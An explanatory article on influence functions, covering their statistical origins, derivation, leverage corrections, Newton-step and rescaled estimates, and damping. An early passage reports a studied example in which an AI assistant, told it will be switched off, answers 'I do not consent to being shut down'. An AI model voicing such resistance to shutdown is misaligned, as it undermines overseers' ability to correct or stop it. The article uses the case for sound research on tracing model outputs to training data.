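# Influence functions for neural networks and large language models

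## Which training examples shaped an output

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point had slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how much single observations affect an estimate. Machine learning researchers use it to trace a model's output back to its training data. They give each training example a score that estimates how much extra weight on that example would raise or lower the probability of the output. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the technique to neural networks, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

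In one example that Grosse and colleagues examined, an AI assistant is told that an experiment is over and that it needs to be switched off, and is then asked for its consent. It calls this unfortunate news and replies, "I do not consent to being shut down." The model may have reproduced a story from its training data in which a computer gives almost this speech, or spliced the reply together from a few such stories. Or perhaps no single text comes close, and the model generalised from many passages about characters who would rather go on living. Grosse and colleagues note that a model could produce any one output in many ways, from plain memorisation to creative problem solving.

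The training texts can help where the reply cannot. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language account of the same work by the AI company behind it, sets out what each possibility would look like. If the model splices texts together, the most influential ones should express nearly identical thoughts. If they resemble the reply only in theme, that is a sign of higher-level concepts. (For the shutdown reply, the answer turned out to depend on the size of the model.)

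Mechanistic interpretability instead reverse-engineers the network to find the internal components that carry out a computation. One such component is the induction head, a small mechanism that copies earlier text. A full mechanistic account of the shutdown reply would list the components behind each word, but it might still not show whether one science-fiction novel or ten thousand forum posts had produced them. Influence scores identify training texts but reveal little about the machinery between those texts and the reply. Anthropic treats the two approaches as complementary and expects them to converge eventually.

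### Loss, gradient and curvature

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. Training adjusts the numbers used in that computation, which are called parameters. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the list of all the parameters.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a sequence $z$ of $T$ tokens it is

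$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta),$$

so each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, while tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25 add about 0.69 and 1.39. A training example, for a language model, is usually one such sequence. The query is the output that a researcher wants to explain, usually a prompt with its completion. Grosse and colleagues count only the completion's tokens in the query's loss, so a low value means that the model gives this completion a high probability after this prompt.

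Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $N$ training examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta), \qquad \theta^\star = \text{the } \theta \text{ that minimises } J.$$

Training runs on large networks usually stop before they reach such a minimum. This is a problem for the theory, but the definitions are easiest to state as if training had reached one.

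The gradient of the loss on one example is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose a toy model has a single parameter $\theta$, the data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a data point $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The gradient is then $\theta - z$, and the average loss is lowest at the mean, $\theta^\star = 3$. The three gradients there are 2, 1 and −3. They sum to zero, as gradients at a minimum must, but none of them is zero, so giving any of the three numbers extra weight moves the minimum to where the weighted gradients again sum to zero.

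How far it shifts depends on the curvature. In one dimension, the curvature is the second derivative of the average loss, the rate at which the slope changes as $\theta$ moves. For example, a shallow bowl, $\tfrac12\theta^2$, has a curvature of 1, and a steep one, $50\,\theta^2$, has a curvature of 100. Adding a slope of 1 to each shifts its lowest point by the added slope divided by the curvature, which is 1 for the shallow bowl and 0.01 for the steep one.

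With two parameters, $a$ and $b$, the loss is a landscape over a plane, and it can be steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, like a long narrow valley. The function $50a^2 + \tfrac12 b^2$ has this shape. If one adds a slope of 1 in both directions at once, the minimum moves by 0.01 in $a$ and by 1 in $b$. The tilt was diagonal, yet the minimum slid almost exactly along the valley floor. A single number can't describe curvature of this sort, so one needs a table of second derivatives, the Hessian:

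$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the curvatures along each axis. The other entries measure how the slope in one parameter changes when the other parameter moves, and they are nonzero when the valley runs at an angle to the axes. Dividing by the curvature becomes multiplying by the inverse matrix, $H^{-1}$.

Because $J$ averages over the training data, the Hessian measures how quickly the average training loss would rise if the parameters moved in a given direction. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. One example can shift the parameters further in directions that have little effect on the loss for the other examples. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a language model with 52 billion parameters it has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert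 directly.

### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct way to measure what a training example contributed is to remove it, retrain the model on the rest, and see how the output changes. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. In the toy model, removing the 6 leaves 1 and 2, which lowers the mean from 3 to 1.5, so the leave-one-out effect on $\theta$ is −1.5. For the shutdown reply, the effect would be the change in the loss on the reply after retraining without, say, one page of a novel.

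Nobody can measure this for a large language model by retraining it without each example in turn. Each retrained model shows how removing one example affects every query, but finding which of the $N$ examples mattered most for even one query takes $N$ retrained models. Grosse and colleagues put the cost of pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of text, in the millions of dollars for the models of 2023. Testing just a thousand candidate sequences would mean paying that a thousand times. Methods that retrain on many different subsets of the data, instead of deleting examples one by one, are expensive for the same reason.

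Influence functions measure how fast the minimum would move if the example's weight in the average loss changed by a very small amount $\epsilon$. This rate is a derivative, and one can compute it from the trained model alone. Every example has weight $1/N$ in $J$, so removing it corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$ and adding a second copy to $\epsilon = +1/N$. Multiplying the rate by either value estimates the full effect of that change. Because the estimate is linear in $\epsilon$, it gives removal and addition equal and opposite effects.

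### The jackknife, the influence curve and Cook's distance

By 1972, statisticians had a procedure called the jackknife, which omits each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate, and combines the results to gauge the estimate's variance and reduce its bias. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum of June 1972, Jaeckel proposed slightly reducing an observation's weight instead of omitting it, and taking the limit as the reduction goes to zero. He expected this version to make the theory more natural and to show how statisticians might apply the jackknife in more complicated situations.

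The toy data shows how much error the substitution can introduce. If the 6 has weight $w$ and the other two numbers have weight 1, the mean is $(3 + 6w)/(2 + w)$. At $w = 1$, the mean rises at a rate of exactly 1 per unit of $w$. Extrapolating at that rate to $w = 0$, which removes the 6, predicts a mean of 2, but the true mean is 1.5. The error is large because the 6 makes up a third of the data. With a thousand copies of each number, the predicted and true means after removing a single 6 differ by less than a millionth.

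Jaeckel also worked out the derivative for any estimate $\hat\theta$ that solves an equation of the form $\sum_i h(X_i, \hat\theta) = 0$, where $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the observations. The effect of extra weight on observation $k$ is

$$\hat D_k = -\,\frac{h(X_k,\hat\theta)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h'(X_i,\hat\theta)},$$

where $h'$ is the derivative of $h$ with respect to $\theta$. If $h$ is the gradient of a loss, the numerator is one example's gradient and the denominator is the average curvature, which is the tilt divided by the curvature once more. This is already the influence formula for a model with one parameter. In the toy model it gives 3 for the number 6, and multiplying by $-1/3$, the weight lost on removal, gives the predicted shift of −1.

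The name "influence function" comes from robust statistics, which studies methods that stay reliable when some of the data are bad or the assumptions about them are slightly wrong. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study how it responds to small disturbances. Suppose a typing error changes the data 1, 2, 6 to 1, 2, 600. The mean jumps from 3 to 201, while the median stays at 2. An estimator's influence curve shows how a small amount of contamination at each possible value would move it. The curve grows without limit for the mean and levels off for the median. Hampel wanted to know whether an estimator could be trusted on untidy data, whereas researchers working on neural networks use the derivative to study individual data points.

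In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) wanted to find the critical observations in a data set. Cook's distance measures how far a regression's coefficients move when one data point is deleted, relative to the coefficients' statistical uncertainty. It combines both how poorly the regression fits the point and the point's leverage, which is how strongly its position lets it move the fit.

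One of Cook's examples relates employment to six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The most influential year is 1951, which Cook notes was the first full year of the Korean War. Deleting it moves the coefficients to the edge of their 35% confidence region, whereas Cook would like them to stay well within the 10% region when any point is deleted. The year with the largest residual, after scaling for its standard error, is 1956, but deleting it has little effect by comparison. Looking for the points that fit worst would therefore have missed 1951.

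Cook's measure compares the regression on all $n$ points with the $n$ regressions that each leave one point out. In linear regression, an exact algebraic identity gives all the deletions from the single full fit. Neural networks have no such identity, so the derivative is used to approximate the effect of each deletion. Cook (1986) observed that Hampel's curve relies on the true underlying distribution of the data, and suspected that using it as the foundation for this kind of diagnosis might be more of a hindrance than a help.

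### The sign of an influence score

Throughout, the influence score of a training example $z_m$ on a query $z_q$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z_m, z_q) = \nabla L(z_q,\theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss. A positive score means that more weight on the training example lowers the loss on the query, and so makes the output more probable. A negative score means that more weight makes the output less probable. Dividing the score by $N$ gives the estimated rise in the query's loss when one removes the example.

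If the query in the toy model is the number 5, its gradient at $\theta^\star = 3$ is −2. The training example 6 has a gradient of −3 and the curvature is 1, so the example's score is +6. Extra weight on the 6 does move the mean up towards 5. The training example 1 has a gradient of 2 and a score of −4, because extra weight on it moves the mean further from 5.

Grosse and colleagues use the same sign convention, but Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front. Their formula gives the change in the query's loss as the example's weight increases, so a negative value marks an example that helps the model's prediction, and the training example that scores 6 here would score −6. Papers also use words instead of signs. "Helpful", "proponent" and "excitatory" describe an example with a positive score as defined above, and "harmful", "opponent" and "inhibitory" describe one with a negative score.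 "Helpful" can mislead when the query is an unwanted output, because a text that made the shutdown reply more likely also counts as helpful.

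## Deriving the influence formula

To derive the formula, treat the trained parameters as a function of the weight on one example. Give the training example $z_m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum of the training loss then lies at

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \text{the } \theta \text{ that minimises } J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta).$$

Grosse and colleagues call this the response function. At $\epsilon = 0$ it equals $\theta^\star$, the parameters of the trained model, and its derivative there is the rate we want to find.

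The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\epsilon$ close to zero

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

The left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ varies, which means that its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. Working out that derivative with the chain and product rules gives

$$\left[\nabla^2 J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))\right]\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

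Now set $\epsilon = 0$. The second term in the brackets disappears, the first becomes the Hessian $H$, and solving for the rate of change leaves

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

This is how fast the parameters move. The loss on the query $z_q$ changes because the parameters do, and the chain rule multiplies the two rates:

$$\frac{d L(z_q,\theta^\star(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla L(z_q,\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star) = -\,\mathcal{I}(z_m,z_q).$$

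For removal, where $\epsilon = -1/N$, the estimated change in the parameters is $\tfrac1N H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$ and the estimated change in the query's loss is $\tfrac1N\,\mathcal{I}(z_m,z_q)$. The last step also works for any other smooth function of the parameters, such as an output of the network before it is converted to a probability.

### Where each premise enters

The derivation rests on four premises, and each one enters at a different step.

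1. Training has reached a minimum, and there is only one. The first-order condition needs this. If training stopped early, the gradient at the trained parameters isn't zero and the condition already fails at $\epsilon = 0$. If there are several minima, $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ doesn't pick out a single point, and two training runs could end far apart for reasons that have nothing to do with $z_m$.
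2. The loss has second derivatives. Differentiating the first-order condition needs this.
3. The Hessian is invertible. Solving for the rate needs this, and so does the assumption that $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ varies smoothly at all. A single minimum is not enough. The function $\theta^4$ has one, at zero, but its curvature there is zero, and adding a slope of $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to $-(\epsilon/4)^{1/3}$. The rate of that movement at $\epsilon = 0$ is infinite.
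4. Removing the example changes the model only a little. Nothing needs this until the very end, when one puts $-1/N$ in place of an infinitely small $\epsilon$.

The first three premises make the derivative exact, and the fourth determines whether it accurately predicts the effect of an actual removal. Koh and Liang satisfy the first three by assuming that the average training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, with a Hessian whose eigenvalues are all positive. Such a loss is shaped like a single bowl with no flat directions at the bottom, unlike the losses of deep networks. Even with such a loss, the fourth premise can fail, as a very small regression shows.

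### A regression with three points

As an example, we fit a model with one parameter, which predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) with the loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$. The first two points lie on the line $y = x$, and the third lies well above it.

The loss on a point has gradient $x(\theta x - y)$ and second derivative $x^2$. The gradients sum to zero when $(1+4+9)\,\theta = 1+4+18$, so $\theta^\star = 23/14 \approx 1.643$. The Hessian is the average of the second derivatives, $H = 14/3$.

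At $\theta^\star$ the gradient on (3, 6) is $-45/14 \approx -3.214$. The rate of change is therefore

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -\frac{3}{14}\times\left(-\frac{45}{14}\right) = \frac{135}{196} \approx 0.689,$$

and multiplying by $-1/3$ predicts that removing the point will change $\theta$ by −0.230. To check, refit the model on the other two points. They both lie on $y = x$, so the new value is exactly 1 and the true change is −0.643, nearly three times the prediction. Removing (1, 1) goes much better.

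| Point removed | Gradient at $\theta^\star$ | Predicted change in $\theta$ | True change in $\theta$ | True ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.643 | +0.046 | +0.049 | 1.08 |
| (2, 2) | 2.571 | +0.184 | +0.257 | 1.40 |
| (3, 6) | −3.214 | −0.230 | −0.643 | 2.80 |

Let the query be the point (2, 2). Its gradient is 2.571, so the influence score of (3, 6) on it is $2.571 \times \tfrac{3}{14} \times (-3.214) \approx -1.771$. The score is negative because extra weight on (3, 6) moves the line away from (2, 2). Dividing by 3 predicts that removing (3, 6) will change the query's loss by −0.590. The loss actually falls from 0.827 to zero, because the refitted line passes through the query.

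The formula predicts the change in the query's loss more accurately than the shift in $\theta$, but only because two errors partly cancel. First, it understates the shift in $\theta$ by a factor of 2.8. Second, the chain rule extends the query's loss along a straight line, while the real loss is a parabola that flattens towards its minimum. For the true shift of −0.643, the straight line gives a fall of 1.653, which is twice the real one. Together, the two errors make the predicted fall in loss too small by a factor of 1.4.

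### Leverage

The gradient of the point (3, 6) pulls $\theta$ upwards, and its curvature limits how far the other points can move $\theta$. Removing the point removes both effects, but the influence formula removes only the gradient. The second derivatives of the three points sum to 14, and without the third point they sum to 5. Dividing the gradient's magnitude, 45/14, by 14 gives the predicted decrease in $\theta$ of 0.230, and dividing it by 5 gives the true decrease of 0.643.

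The derivation drops the term $\epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))$, which is zero at $\epsilon = 0$ but not at $\epsilon = -1/3$. For this regression, the full response function is $\theta^\star(\epsilon) = (23+54\epsilon)/(14+27\epsilon)$. Its slope rises from 0.689 at $\epsilon = 0$ to 5.4 at $\epsilon = -1/3$, where the point is removed, and falls as $\epsilon$ increases above 0. Adding a second copy of (3, 6) raises $\theta$ by 0.140, whereas the formula predicts 0.230. Removing the point changes $\theta$ by more than four times as much as adding a copy, but a linear estimate gives both changes the same size.

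The share of the total curvature that one point supplies is its leverage,

$$h_m = \frac{x_m^2}{\sum_i x_i^2},$$

which is 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14 for the three points. Leverage also measures how closely the fit follows a single point: if the $y$ value of (3, 6) rises by 1, the line at $x = 3$ rises by 9/14. For a squared-error loss the correction is exact:

$$\text{true change in } \theta = \frac{\text{predicted change in } \theta}{1-h_m}.$$

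The factors $1/(1-h_m)$ are 14/13, 14/10 and 14/5, which are the ratios in the table's last column. The same correction fixes the estimate for the mean of 1, 2 and 6. Each number contributes a third of the curvature, so the predicted shift of −1 becomes −1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = −1.5.

Leverage explains why the number of parameters matters. In ordinary linear regression, if the data determine all $d$ parameters, the leverages sum to $d$, so the average leverage is $d/N$. With 10 parameters and 10,000 points, the average is 0.001 and the correction is negligible. With 3,000 parameters and 4,000 points, it is 0.75, and the true effect of removing a typical point is about four times what the influence formula predicts.

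### One Newton step

Newton's method minimises a function by replacing it, at the current point, with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature, and then jumping to the minimum of that quadratic. To estimate the effect of removing a set $T$ of training examples, one can start at $\theta^\star$ and take a single Newton step on the loss that leaves $T$ out. Written next to the influence estimate for the same set, it is

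$$\hat\theta_{\text{influence}} = \theta^\star + \frac1N H^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^\star), \qquad \hat\theta_{\text{Newton}} = \theta^\star + \frac1N H_{-T}^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^\star),$$

where $H_{-T}$ is the Hessian after subtracting the contributions of the examples in $T$. The two expressions differ only in which Hessian they invert. If the loss is quadratic, as in the regression above, the Newton step lands exactly on the retrained model. For other losses it is off only to the extent that the curvature changes between $\theta^\star$ and the new minimum.

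Koh and Liang's derivation includes the Newton step as an intermediate result. They expand the first-order condition to first order in the parameter shift, which gives the inverse of $H + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z_m,\theta^\star)$. They then drop all terms smaller than $\epsilon$, which removes the example's own curvature.

Influence estimates are easier to compute than Newton steps for many different sets of removed examples, because they all use the same inverse Hessian, while the Newton step needs a new inverse for each set. The influence estimate for a set is also the sum of the estimates for its members, so sorting the examples is enough to find the $k$ with the largest combined estimated effect. This doesn't work for the Newton step, because its correction to the Hessian depends on the whole set.

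### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a compromise. They compute a Newton step for each example on its own and add the results:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rescaled}} = \theta^\star + \frac1N\sum_{i\in T} H_{-i}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta^\star).$$

For linear regression, logistic regression and similar models, this means dividing each example's influence estimate by $1-h_i$, which requires no further matrix inversion. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability $\hat y$ that an input belongs to one of two classes, the leverage is $h_i = \tfrac1N\,\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$. An example that the model classifies very confidently has $\hat y_i$ near 0 or 1, and therefore little leverage.

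The rescaled estimate equals the Newton step when a single point is removed, but summing the rescaled estimates only approximates that step when a set is removed. For example, removing both (1, 1) and (2, 2) from the regression leaves only (3, 6) and raises $\theta$ by 0.357. The plain influence estimates sum to 0.230 and the rescaled ones to 0.307, which is still too low because each correction is computed with the other point still in the data.

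Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on two-class problems with images, emails and sound recordings. They turned each item into a list of numerical features, usually with a pretrained network, and fitted a logistic regression to these. The data sets had 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples. They then removed 0.1% to 5% of the examples, sometimes at random and sometimes in clusters of similar items, refitted the model, and compared the actual changes in its predictions and losses with the estimates. The influence estimates were typically too small. The rescaled estimates mostly agreed with both the Newton step and the refitted model, with visible errors on the sound recordings.

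Two further comparisons support the leverage explanation. On film reviews with 512 features, the plain and rescaled estimates were similar when the examples far outnumbered the features, and the plain estimates got worse as the researchers discarded more of the data. On a set of dog and fish images with more features than examples, plain influence became accurate only under strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. The penalty adds curvature that doesn't change when examples are removed, so each example contributes a smaller share of the total curvature.

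People mostly use influence scores to rank examples, and underestimating every effect by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. In 2019, Koh and three colleagues observed that influence estimates for groups of examples tend to be too small but correlate well with the real effects, and left the reason open. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that the correlation holds because the rescaling factors, which always exceed 1, are often about equal across a data set. If so, it should fail when the factors vary. An example with an estimated effect of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5 has a corrected effect of 1.6, so it matters more than one with an estimated effect of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1, whose corrected effect is 1.11. Rubinstein and Hopkins found such a failure on images of cats and dogs, where the ratio of real to estimated effect varied so much with the method of choosing the set to remove that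 a larger influence estimate did not always mean a larger real effect.

This also matters when searching for corrupted data. In another experiment, they added a mislabelled picture, such as a car labelled "truck", to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that same picture. Plain influence tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled version came much closer. They do not consider the method a secure defence against deliberate data poisoning.

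Their theorem bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step, and says nothing directly about retraining. It assumes that each example's loss is convex, and it uses five constants:

- $C_R$ is an upper limit on the rescaling factor, so no single example may supply nearly all of the curvature in any direction.
- $C_\ell$ limits the size of each example's gradient, relative to the total curvature.
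- $\delta$ limits how far the curvatures of two different examples overlap, and $\gamma$ how far one example's curvature overlaps with another's gradient.
- $\eta$ limits the overlap between the query's gradient and the curvature of any one example.

If one removes at most $k$ examples, and $k \le 1/(2\delta C_R)$, the two estimates of the effect on the query differ by no more than

$$k^2\,\eta\,(1+2C_R)\,(\gamma + C_R C_\ell\,\delta).$$

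In high dimensions the vectors of different examples tend to be nearly at right angles, which keeps $\delta$ and $\gamma$ small. For linear regression on random Gaussian data, Rubinstein and Hopkins work out informally that the gap is small relative to the estimate as long as $k$ is well below $N/\sqrt d$. The Newton step is exact in this setting, so the same holds for the gap between the estimate and retraining. They compare this with earlier guarantees for plain influence, which apply only up to about $N/d^2$ removals. With 10,000 examples and 100 parameters, the two limits are 1,000 removals and one removal, ignoring constants and logarithms. These limits reflect what people have been able to prove, and plain influence may do better than its guarantee.

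### How the errors grow with dimension

Earlier proofs bounding the difference between the Newton step and retraining assumed that the curvature has a positive lower limit over the whole parameter space. Logistic regression has no such limit, because its predictions become more confident as the parameters grow, and the curvature then shrinks exponentially. Regularisation of strength $\lambda$ supplies a limit, but the error bound then scales as $1/\lambda^3$, and the values of $\lambda$ that give the best predictions are small, around $d/N$. With such values, the error bound grows as the amount of data increases.

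Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, make assumptions about the loss only near the Newton step. Suppose the loss without the removed examples has a curvature of at least $c$ in every direction within a distance $r$ of the end of the Newton step. Suppose also that, at every point along the step, the change in the Hessian from its starting value, multiplied by the step, has length at most $b$. If $b/c < r$, that loss has a local minimum within $b/c$ of the end of the step. The gradient there would be zero if the Hessian were constant along the step, so the change in the Hessian leaves a gradient of length at most $b$. Moving away from the end of the step, the curvature adds an upward slope of at least $c$ per unit of distance, which outweighs any remaining downward slope beyond $b/c$. If the loss is convex, the local minimum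 is the retrained model.

To get rates, they apply this to logistic regression on Gaussian features, with $k$ and $d$ both far below $\sqrt N$ and an ideal parameter vector of fixed length. Up to logarithmic factors, the distances between the parameter vectors grow as follows.

| Distance | Random set of $k$ examples | Worst possible set of $k$ examples |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | $kd/N^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/N^2$ |
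| Influence estimate to Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/N^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/N^2$ |

These are both upper and lower bounds. For a single removed example, the influence estimate's error is about $\sqrt d$ times the Newton step's, or about ten times for a model with 100 parameters. Removing the example shifts the parameters by roughly $\sqrt d/N$, so the influence estimate's relative error is about $d/N$. In linear regression that is the average leverage, so the general theory agrees with the three-point example. The Newton step's advantage is clearest when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. For the worst possible set of more than $d$ examples, the two distances grow at the same rate.

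The rescaled estimate nearly matches the Newton step for worst-case sets but is less accurate for large random ones. Removing a tenth of the data at random lowers the curvature by about a tenth in every direction, and corrections computed one example at a time miss most of that. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore also multiply the rescaled estimate by $N/(N-k)$, which takes almost no extra computation and restores the accuracy of the Newton step. In tests on 65,536 synthetic examples with 512 features and on the film reviews, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were much more accurate than the other two, especially for large removals. In the synthetic test $d$ was twice $\sqrt N$, outside the range that the theorem covers. They conjecture that the rates for random sets hold until $k$ or $d$ reaches some fixed fraction of $N$, but have not proved it.

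The bounds limit the length of the error but not its direction, even though the error's effect on a particular query depends on both. For a loss with many minima, the general theorem shows only that some local minimum lies near the Newton step, not that retraining would reach it.

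## The inverse Hessian as a measure of similarity between examples

The influence formula handles the query and the training example in the same way, so one can read the score as a measure of how similar the two examples are to the trained model. Mathematicians call this kind of similarity measure a kernel. A kernel turns each item into a vector by a fixed rule $\phi$ and takes the inner product of the two vectors:

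$$k(a,b)=\phi(a)^\top\phi(b).$$

The influence score is a kernel whenever the Hessian is positive definite, which means that the curvature is positive in every direction. In that case $H^{-1}$ is the square of a symmetric matrix, $H^{-1/2}$. If $g_q$ and $g_m$ are the gradients of the query and the training example, one can give one factor of $H^{-1/2}$ to each:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_m,z_q)=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m=\left(H^{-1/2}g_q\right)^\top\left(H^{-1/2}g_m\right).$$

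Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the score this way and call the transformed vectors whitened gradients. It follows that an example's influence on itself is never negative, because it is the squared length of a vector, and that swapping the training example and the query doesn't change the score.

The Hessian's eigenvectors $v_j$ show what the transformation does. They are perpendicular directions, and in the long narrow valley from the introduction they run across the valley and along its floor. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the curvature along $v_j$. In these terms the score is

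$$\mathcal{I}(z_m,z_q)=\sum_j\frac{(v_j^\top g_q)(v_j^\top g_m)}{\lambda_j}.$$

The similarity between two examples is a sum over the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Each term is the product of the two gradients' components along an eigenvector, divided by the curvature in that direction. Directions that the rest of the training data hardly constrain therefore get the most weight.

Suppose the valley has a curvature of 100 across it and 1 along it, and the query's gradient is (3, 1). Training example A has the gradient (2, 0), which points across the valley, and training example B has the gradient (0, 2), which points along it. The gradient dot product, which ignores curvature, is 6 for A and 2 for B. The influence score is 6/100 = 0.06 for A and 2/1 = 2 for B, so B now ranks higher. A's gradient lines up better with the query's, but extra weight on A barely moves the parameters, because moving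 them across the valley sharply raises the loss on the other examples.

### Damping

A network's Hessian may have no curvature in some directions, in which case it has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so that each direction is divided by $\lambda_j+\lambda$ instead of $\lambda_j$. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses the damped version as the practical influence score. Klochkov and Liu (2024) point out in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* that a small constant may not be enough if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. This is one reason researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues.

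Damping also changes what the score measures. In the example, the two scores become $6/(100+\lambda)$ and $2/(1+\lambda)$.

| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0600 | 2.0000 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.0594 | 1.0000 | 0.06 |
| 48.5 | 0.0404 | 0.0404 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.0055 | 0.0020 | 2.73 |

The examples tie at $\lambda=48.5$, and above that A ranks first. As $\lambda$ grows, the ratio of their scores approaches 3, the ratio of their gradient dot products. Increasing the damping therefore moves the relative scores from those given by undamped influence toward those given by the gradient dot product. Two papers that use different damping may rank the same training examples differently, even if both call the result influence.

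Klochkov and Liu make this explicit by multiplying the damped inverse by $\lambda$, which doesn't affect the ranking. Each component of a gradient then gets the weight $\lambda/(\lambda_j+\lambda)$, which is close to 0 where the curvature $\lambda_j$ is far above the damping $\lambda$ and close to 1 where it is far below.

For OPT 1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, Klochkov and Liu estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton Hessian at about 780 and the average at about 0.000009. The eigenvalues then sum to about 12,000, so at most about 2,400 of them can be 5 or larger. With the damping of 5 that they used, only the directions with those eigenvalues lose half their weight or more. For this model, then, the damped score is the gradient dot product with reduced weight on a tiny fraction of the directions.

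Those few directions can matter a lot because text gradients tend to be large in them. For a model that predicts tokens, the Gauss-Newton Hessian measures how much the gradients vary in each direction across next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the high-curvature directions might reflect general coherence, sentence structure and keywords, while the flatter ones carry more specific content. They compare the inverse Hessian's effect to TF-IDF, a search formula that gives less weight to words that appear in more texts. They show that influence reduces to a form of TF-IDF for a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

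The researchers tested the idea on ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. For example, they paired a statement that Leonardo's *Mona Lisa* is among the most famous paintings in the world with a statement that it is one of the most renowned artworks globally. After they divided out the lengths of the vectors, unrelated sentences generally scored as more similar by their gradients than by influence, so influence consistently separated the paraphrases from the unrelated sentences. Twenty sentences are enough to illustrate the effect, but not to show what the high-curvature directions represent.

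### Other ways of comparing two examples

Several familiar similarity measures differ from the influence score in the vectors they compare, or in the matrix they place between them.

| Measure | Vector for each example | Matrix | Depends on the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Input or embedding | None | No |
| Neural tangent kernel | Gradient of the network's output | None | No |
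| Gradient dot product | Gradient of the loss | None | Yes |
| Fisher kernel | Gradient of the log-probability | Inverse Fisher information | Yes |
| Influence score | Gradient of the loss | Inverse Hessian, usually damped | Yes |

A nearest-neighbour search finds training inputs close to the query, comparing either the raw inputs or their embeddings, the vectors that a network computes for them internally. Two identical photographs are perfect neighbours even if one is labelled "dog" and the other "cat". Their loss gradients may well point in opposite directions, in which case each would have a negative influence on the other. In practice the two methods pick very different examples. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, compared the top influential examples with the nearest neighbours for 10,000 test images. The two lists shared only 1.3% to 2.7% of their members in a logistic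 regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and even fewer in a small network for classifying photographs.

*Simfluence* relates the gradient dot product to influence by considering how one more training step on an example would change the query's loss. If the step is ordinary gradient descent, the loss falls in proportion to the gradient dot product. If it is a second-order step, which first multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian, the loss falls in proportion to the influence score. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) applies the first-order idea to the actual training run by adding up dot products from several points along it.

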